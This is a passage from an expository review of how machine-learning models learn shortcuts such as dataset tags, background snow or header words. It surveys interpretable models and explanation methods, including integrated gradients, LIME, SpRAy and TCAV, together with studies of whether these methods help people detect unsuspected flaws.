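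*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only one sentence of each pair did better than always giving the most common answer. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from a system given both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four, the model gave the most common answer every time, though those datasets might still have flaws that a better model could use.

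Removing part of the input exposed the flaw in these datasets, and this test is easy to run and needs no outside data. But, as Lee and colleagues note, a model that receives both sentences might not use the shortcut. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into easy examples, which their one-sentence program had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the system relied partly on the same clues as the one-sentence program, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The system also used other information, since it correctly answered most of the examples that the one-sentence program got wrong.

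Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily fix the data. If researchers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two kinds of sentence and become a new clue. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) took another approach, collecting examples that existing models got wrong over three rounds. Models given only one sentence did poorly on the new data. But in the second and third rounds, a leading language model trained on these examples scored about 43% with both sentences and 42% with only one, so it gained almost nothing from the other sentence.

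### Models pretrained on large collections

Developers now often adapt a large model that someone else has trained on a huge dataset to their own task. Much of this pretraining is unsupervised, meaning that it doesn't use task-specific labels. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with the text that accompanied them. A model pretrained without diagnoses may still learn a shortcut to a diagnosis.

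Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that a pretrained model can pass a flaw on to a classifier built on top of it. They trained a small classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, to detect COVID-19 in a dataset that combined NIH images with images from the web. The classifier's accuracy averaged 88.6% over the two classes. It was right on every NIH image, but it wrongly classified 40% of the negative images from the web as COVID-19.

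An explanation method identified text printed on the scans as a likely cause. PubMedCLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, and the classifier tends to treat images with similar lists alike. For any two images, the method calculates how much each pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to their similarity. For two COVID-19 patients, it attributed the similarity of their scans largely to the printed text. The method needed no information about where the images came from, but the researchers had reason to expect a problem because they had built the dataset in the same way as the earlier COVID-19 collections.

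The researchers found similar shortcuts in everyday photographs. The similarity CLIP computed between two pictures of garbage trucks depended on a logo in the corner, and its accuracy at naming types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck itself. But in pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people. When the researchers kept only pictures that contained people, with the types of fish balanced, Barlow Twins' accuracy at naming the fish fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, and SimCLR's from 82.2% to 78.6%.

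The models' different shortcuts suggest that the training method matters as well as the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and printed words and faces help it do that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and they can often do so by detecting a person in the middle of the picture. These drops are much smaller than those of the COVID-19 detectors, but a flaw in a pretrained model can affect every system that developers build on it.

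A more serious failure occurred in a factory inspection task. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. Using their explanation method, they found that the detector relied partly on very fine patterns in the background. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed those patterns away. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though image quality had improved.

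More recent models show similar behaviour. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed it from the picture. The model may be relying on a shortcut, since a model that has learned what an object usually looks like can answer most questions about it without using the picture. It may also have failed to make out the detail. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to find out which parts of the input the answer depended on. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examines a related problem called language bias, in which text influences the answer too much compared with the image. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to remove misleading correlations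 that a model has learned.

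## Seeing which inputs and concepts drive a decision

Testing a model at another hospital can show that it relies on something other than the disease, but not what that is. People can see what a model relies on if they use one simple enough to read. For a network too complicated to read, they can measure how much each part of an input, or a concept such as stripes, affects the output.

### Models that people can read

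In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team decided not to use them on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces this decision to a rule that a less accurate but readable program had learned from the data: patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

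The rule was true of these patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually put asthmatic patients straight into intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that learned the rule might advise sending asthmatic patients home. A held-out test could not reveal this danger because the test patients had received the same care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that an insurer estimating its costs would want a model to use this pattern, so whether it is a flaw depends on what the model is for.

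The team knew ways to correct the asthma error in the neural network, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, it might have treated pregnancy as protective for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead, which gives each feature a single weight, so they could change the weight for asthma directly.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a generalized additive model. It has one curve per feature:

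risk score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve fitted in training. Logistic regression restricts these curves to straight lines. The constant β₀ sets the average risk, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of death.

If β₀ is −2.2 and every curve contributes zero, the probability is about 10%. The curve for age adds 0.35 for a patient of 86, raising the probability to 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to about 30% or more. Anyone can check each contribution on the curves.

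The researchers then added ten terms that each depend on a pair of features. One shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer can't express. The final model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the other two here.

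Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as the researchers expected. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, which they had not known. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed this. The curve for heart rate showed that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero. Users can delete or redraw a faulty curve without changing the others.

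A readable model still needs careful interpretation. A curve shows how the model uses a feature, which may differ from how that feature affects patients, and adding or removing a correlated feature can change the curve. A model can also have too many terms for anyone to study them all. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000, so the researchers listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's score.

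Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers while misdescribing how it reaches them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the American data that Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial program used in American bail and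 parole decisions, of depending on race.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people typed in 1% of those entries wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error. In a project on electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

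Others doubt that readable models are enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* responds that they cannot adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average. The pneumonia network had the best test score, but using it could have worsened outcomes by changing the care patients received. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models need explaining too.

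Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data in which every column means something. A single pixel in a photograph means little, so a curve for each pixel would explain almost nothing. Rudin reports that developers can make image models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, but people who already have a standard network need a way to examine it.

### Scoring each part of an input

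Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. (Influence functions score the training examples instead.) The simplest score is the gradient. If F(x) is the model's output, the score for input number i is

∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. Take the function f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

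To avoid this problem, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

score for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 until 2α reaches 1, halfway along the line, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in output from 0 to 1. With several inputs, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). For a real network, a program approximates the integral using 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

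The scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get a score of zero even if the model relies on their being black.

Two reasonable methods can also disagree. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is zero for both inputs, and the actual values are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in output. Whichever input is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

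They based their method on mathematical requirements because they could not find an experiment that isolated errors in attribution. For instance, researchers can blank out the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the output changes, but it might change only because the network has never seen an image with holes in it.

Gradients require white-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a black-box method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. For an image, it works like this:

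1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight π, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula g that assigns a number to each of a few patches, such as ten, and adds up the numbers for those still visible. Choose the numbers that make this sum over the copies as small as possible:

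sum of π × (f(copy) − g(copy))²

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The model's probability for "wolf" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.15 with only the animal and 0.10 with neither. The formula 0.10 + 0.75 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four results, so the snow adds 15 times as much to the probability as the animal does.

The formula describes the model only near that photograph. If the model behaves too irregularly even there, no linear formula will fit well, but users can detect this by measuring the fit. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia photograph "retro". The colour covers the whole image, so no single patch is responsible for the label.

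### A wolf detector that looked for snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

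Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
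|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since nearly all the students then identified the snow. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The researchers had also planted this clue, and it was easy to recognise, whereas a flaw that nobody suspects is harder to find.

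Another of their examples involved a flaw they hadn't planted. They trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

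Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words. It scored lower on held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The researchers asked people recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, which classifier would work better in the real world. After comparing explanations for a few messages, most chose the second, which was the right choice despite its lower held-out score.

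### Sorting thousands of explanations

Examining explanations one at a time is slow and can miss a shortcut that affects few images. If the clue appears in 1% of images, a person who looks at 100 random explanations has a 37% chance of seeing none that involve it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore group similar explanations before anyone looks at them. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, has these steps:

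1. Compute a relevance map for each image of a class, showing how much every pixel contributed to the answer. The researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two units below contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
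3. Compare the maps and group similar ones by spectral clustering. This treats each map as a point linked to the maps it resembles, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Estimate how many groups are clearly separate. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump from one to the next indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups and judge whether each one reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

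Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique older than deep networks, and scored well on horses in testing. Its explanations for horse photographs fell into four groups. In one group, the important pixels were on the horse and rider, and in another they were on hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, centred on a corner tag naming the picture's source.

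About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and apparently nobody had noticed that it distinguished them from the other photographs. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's confidence in its answer fell sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained on the same collection used the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its output.

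The researchers had already seen the tag in individual relevance maps, so SpRAy only rediscovered it. The result for aeroplanes is better evidence that the method can find something new. The deep network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and SpRAy revealed that the network was using it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers, which confirmed that it mattered.

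SpRAy depends on the quality of the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues object that layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output, because the scores depend on how each network does the calculation. The clusters may also be hard to find. Delzer and Bender note that maps of deeper layers can separate clues that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. But in their experiments, SpRAy still had difficulty with complex features and with data in which some groups had very few examples. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a two-dimensional plot, based on the clustering calculation, that shows the groups as clouds of points.

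### Testing for a concept

A relevance map shows which pixels are important, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, a picture of a husky, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same. A person who saw only the first map might think the network had a good reason for its answer.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV that measures how a concept chosen by a person affects a network's answers. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, for example, they do the following:

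1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
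4. For each zebra picture, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v. This is the directional derivative:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for that picture, and h calculates the zebra score from them. If S is positive, more "stripiness" would make the network more confident that the picture shows a zebra. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive:

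TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction v. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They reject the concept if its average score doesn't differ reliably from 0.5. In one network, this test removed a misleadingly high score for dots in the zebra class. Delzer and Bender describe a newer way of calculating the direction that is less sensitive to noise. It uses how the activations vary with the presence of the concept.

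Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" mattered for identifying fire engines in two widely used image networks, as expected. The concept "female" also mattered for identifying aprons, and one racial group for ping-pong balls, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race.

They also tested TCAV where they could check the answer. They added written captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions that were wrong to different degrees. To learn whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy with the captions removed. TCAV scores closely matched the results for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as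 likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that one kind of aneurysm, more typical of moderate disease, had a fairly high score for the mild grade. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give this sign less weight in mild cases. The doctor could recognise the problem because the researchers had tested this sign as a concept.

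TCAV can test only concepts that someone has named and illustrated with examples. Researchers could have used it with a collection of source tags to test whether a network relied on the tags to recognise horses, but only if they already suspected this. They can use SpRAy without suspecting a particular feature, but they then have to work out what the images in each group have in common.

### Using language models to name the patterns

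Recent methods are meant to reduce this work. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use relevance maps from three networks. The first is the network being examined. The second does the same task but was trained on data in which a chosen attribute, such as sex, is roughly balanced. The third predicts the attribute itself.

For each image, they remove the part of the maps that the balanced network explains, then check whether the first network still focuses on the same regions as the attribute network. If so, it may be using the attribute as a shortcut. They then group the images by where the two networks' focus overlaps. In tests on five datasets, they found that a single dataset could contain several patterns with different error rates, which an average over all the images would have hidden. However, the method requires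 an attribute chosen beforehand and labels for it.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use language models to describe the patterns a classifier relies on, without having to propose concepts first. They cut each recording into pieces a tenth of a second long, silence different pieces, and measure how the classifier's output changes. They keep only the most important tenth of the recording, and six audio-language models then write captions for it.

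For each of the six captioning models, another language model reads that model's descriptions of 30 recordings from a class and lists five sounds that recur there but not in other classes. The researchers keep a sound only if it appears on at least three of the six lists, because a single captioning model may report sounds that aren't there.

To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each kind, they trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second, irrelevant sound, such as laughter with applause. They then tested it on recordings with and without the second sound. The accuracy in the table is the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it rejected.

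| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the accompanying sound | Accuracy without it | Sounds listed by the method, with number of captioning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
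| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking (6), sneezing, grunting and whimpering (4 each) |

In the first four cases, accuracy fell significantly without the accompanying sound, so the classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly named three of these shortcuts, but described the wind only as a "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. It did not list the clock, which the dog classifier apparently didn't use.

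The researchers also trained classifiers on recordings without the accompanying sounds, and the method listed none of those sounds for these classifiers. But it listed "explosion" and "beep" for applause. The captioning models had mistaken clapping for an explosion, and the beep may have been a truncated piece of music. A developer who did not know the data would have to investigate such false leads along with the real ones.

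The results may also make the method look more precise than it is. Silencing a tenth of a second removes every sound in it. If people laugh while others clap, the captioning models will detect both in the pieces that affect the decision, even if the classifier responds only to the clapping. The results from classifiers trained without laughter don't rule this out, because their recordings contained no laughter. The dog recordings are a better check because they contained clock sounds and the method listed none, but they are only one case.

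## Whether explanations reveal a flaw nobody suspected

In many demonstrations of these methods, the researchers had planted the flaw or already noticed it. The blue padding that researchers found around the aeroplanes with SpRAy is an exception, but one success doesn't show how often explanations reveal a flaw to people who don't suspect it. To measure that, researchers need to test explanations of models with known flaws on people who haven't been told about the flaws.

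### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A relevance map can reveal a model's flaw only if the map depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested this dependence. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. The replacement destroys what the network has learned, so maps that depend on the model should change.

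Plain gradients changed substantially when the network was randomized, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. It discards negative values as it passes the gradient back towards the pixels, which produces sharp, attractive pictures much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. With integrated gradients, the scores for and against the answer soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so a person comparing the maps by eye might miss the change.

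Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly explains these failures. When a picture contains one centred object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They therefore joined pairs of photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backprop then passed the check, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. They still accept that a map must depend on the model, but they consider the check too weak to show which method is better.

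### Three planted signals

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling apart ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

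They then checked that each model used the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not assigned to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class. If adding a tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into that class, the model's "spurious score" is 0.90. They considered a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

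They compared the explanations using three measures:

- **Known signal:** how closely a flawed model's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the flawed and normal models' maps are on images without the signal. A high score is bad, because nothing in the flawed model's maps would alert anyone.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' maps are on images with the signal. A high score is bad, because people might wrongly suspect the normal model. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the signal.

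They measured the visual similarity of maps on a scale where 1 means identical, and they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
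| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal model's map against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when it was present, but they also marked it for normal models that did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). Guided Backprop was best at marking a known tag but also gave the most false alarms, unsurprisingly for a method that tends to trace edges. No method marked the blur well, even on blurred images.

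Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested those as concepts, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, a statistical test could not distinguish the flawed models' scores from the normal models' scores. However, TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a model's answer, had a similar limitation. The top-ranked images for a flawed model tended to have tags, but the user had to start with a tagged X-ray to see this. A common quality check even gave flawed models better results, because it measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, and all the tagged training images were in that class.

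The researchers also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into pieces and uses the pieces as concepts, so nobody has to propose them. ACE separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the images tested and failed on the stripes and the blur.

### Why an ordinary image hides the flaw

A simplified model shows why a map of an untagged image reveals nothing about a tag. Suppose a flawed model computes

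score = b + 10 × ReLU(t − 0.5)

The variable b is the evidence from the bones, and t measures how closely one corner resembles the tag, from 0 to 1. When the tag is present, t is 1 and the second term adds 5 to the score. When it is absent, t is 0, the number inside the brackets is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. The score is then just b, as it would be in a model that had never learned about tags. The gradient for t is zero because a small change in t leaves the term at zero. The map therefore attributes the whole score to the bones, which is correct for this image.

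Delzer and Bender's heatmaps clearly mark a watermark used by a classifier of smiling faces, but the mapped images contain the watermark. A developer's held-out images would probably include some with the signal. The cause-for-concern measure is harsher because it assumes the developer has none. But a developer who has such images must still choose to look at them and recognise the signal as a problem, and the maps may mark the signal for normal models too.

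### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
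|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, only the model's answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of the methods unless they had been warned, and even then only when they had TCAV scores and the signal was visible. The maps and TCAV scores may have raised some doubt even without a warning, since the median rating fell from 4 for normal models to 3 for flawed ones. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating does little to stop people from using a model that identifies dogs by a tag. Specialists might have done better, since 52 of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning.

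### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. Their artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result evidently depends on how researchers prepare the images. The cause-for-concern figures are also ambiguous. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' standard, so the maps did differ, but maps from two normal networks with different random seeds might differ just as much.

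Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 flawed models and 100 normal ones, each from different starting parameters.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on new images explained by the other 30 models of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, whatever the kind of explanation.

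They tested this on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, planting a small square, a stripe or random noise in the images. On flat shapes, the classifier scored 72% to 83% with integrated-gradients heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. On three-dimensional shapes, it scored 99% to 100% with heatmaps and 68% to 87% with influential examples. Concept explanations did worst in most cases, with scores between 57% and 74%.

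The classifier detected the flaw from heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. It was right for at least 98% of these heatmaps, although people could see no obvious sign of the flaw in them. Ideal heatmaps would contain no information about the flaw in these cases, and when Cardozo and colleagues constructed such heatmaps, the classifier could only guess. Real networks therefore differ in ways that the simple formula above leaves out. Learning a shortcut for one class can apparently change how a network processes the others.

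This is good evidence that the explanations contain more information than people notice, but a developer couldn't easily use that information. The classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the flaw it was meant to detect, and a developer can't supply such examples of an unsuspected flaw. The classifier might also have detected some other effect of training on altered images.

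### Predicting what the model will answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps help people understand a model well enough to predict its answers. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

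The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had never seen heatmaps, and combined the rounds into a "Utility" score. A score of 1 means the heatmaps didn't help. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, computed without the model, in case any map made people pay more attention.

The first task again used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. It misclassified half of the images participants saw, so knowing the animals didn't help them predict its answers. The second task used leaves from two families that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and the third used a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

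| Heatmap method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control, computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On images of wolves and huskies, the top three methods significantly helped people predict the model's answers. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. This study provides better evidence than Ribeiro and colleagues' because it had comparison groups and measured what people could predict. It also counts against the general claim that heatmaps can't reveal a flaw unless someone names it first. But this flaw may have been easy to spot, because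 the background fills much of a photograph and snow is easy to recognise.

SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and plain gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that a standard measure of faithfulness, which removes the most important pixels and records how far the model's score falls, did not predict which maps people found useful. The maps were least useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. A map can show that the model used a fox's ear, for example, but not whether it used the ear's shape, colour or texture. This explanation for why the maps failed remains a hypothesis because there were only three tasks, but it would also apply to a shortcut in the texture of the right object.

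### Language models as readers

A language model can describe a heatmap in words. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, found that adding such descriptions to explanation graphics made 128 participants feel they understood the graphics better and trust them more. Truss and Schmitt did not test whether anyone found a flaw in the model being explained, and more trust would be harmful if that model had one.

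Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used a vision-language model to look for flaws. They trained a network on knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones, had a tag marking left or right. They divided the important parts of each relevance map into seven regions, and the vision-language model judged whether each region was relevant to the diagnosis. The model had short, human-written descriptions of a healthy and an arthritic knee, but nobody had to label which images had tags.

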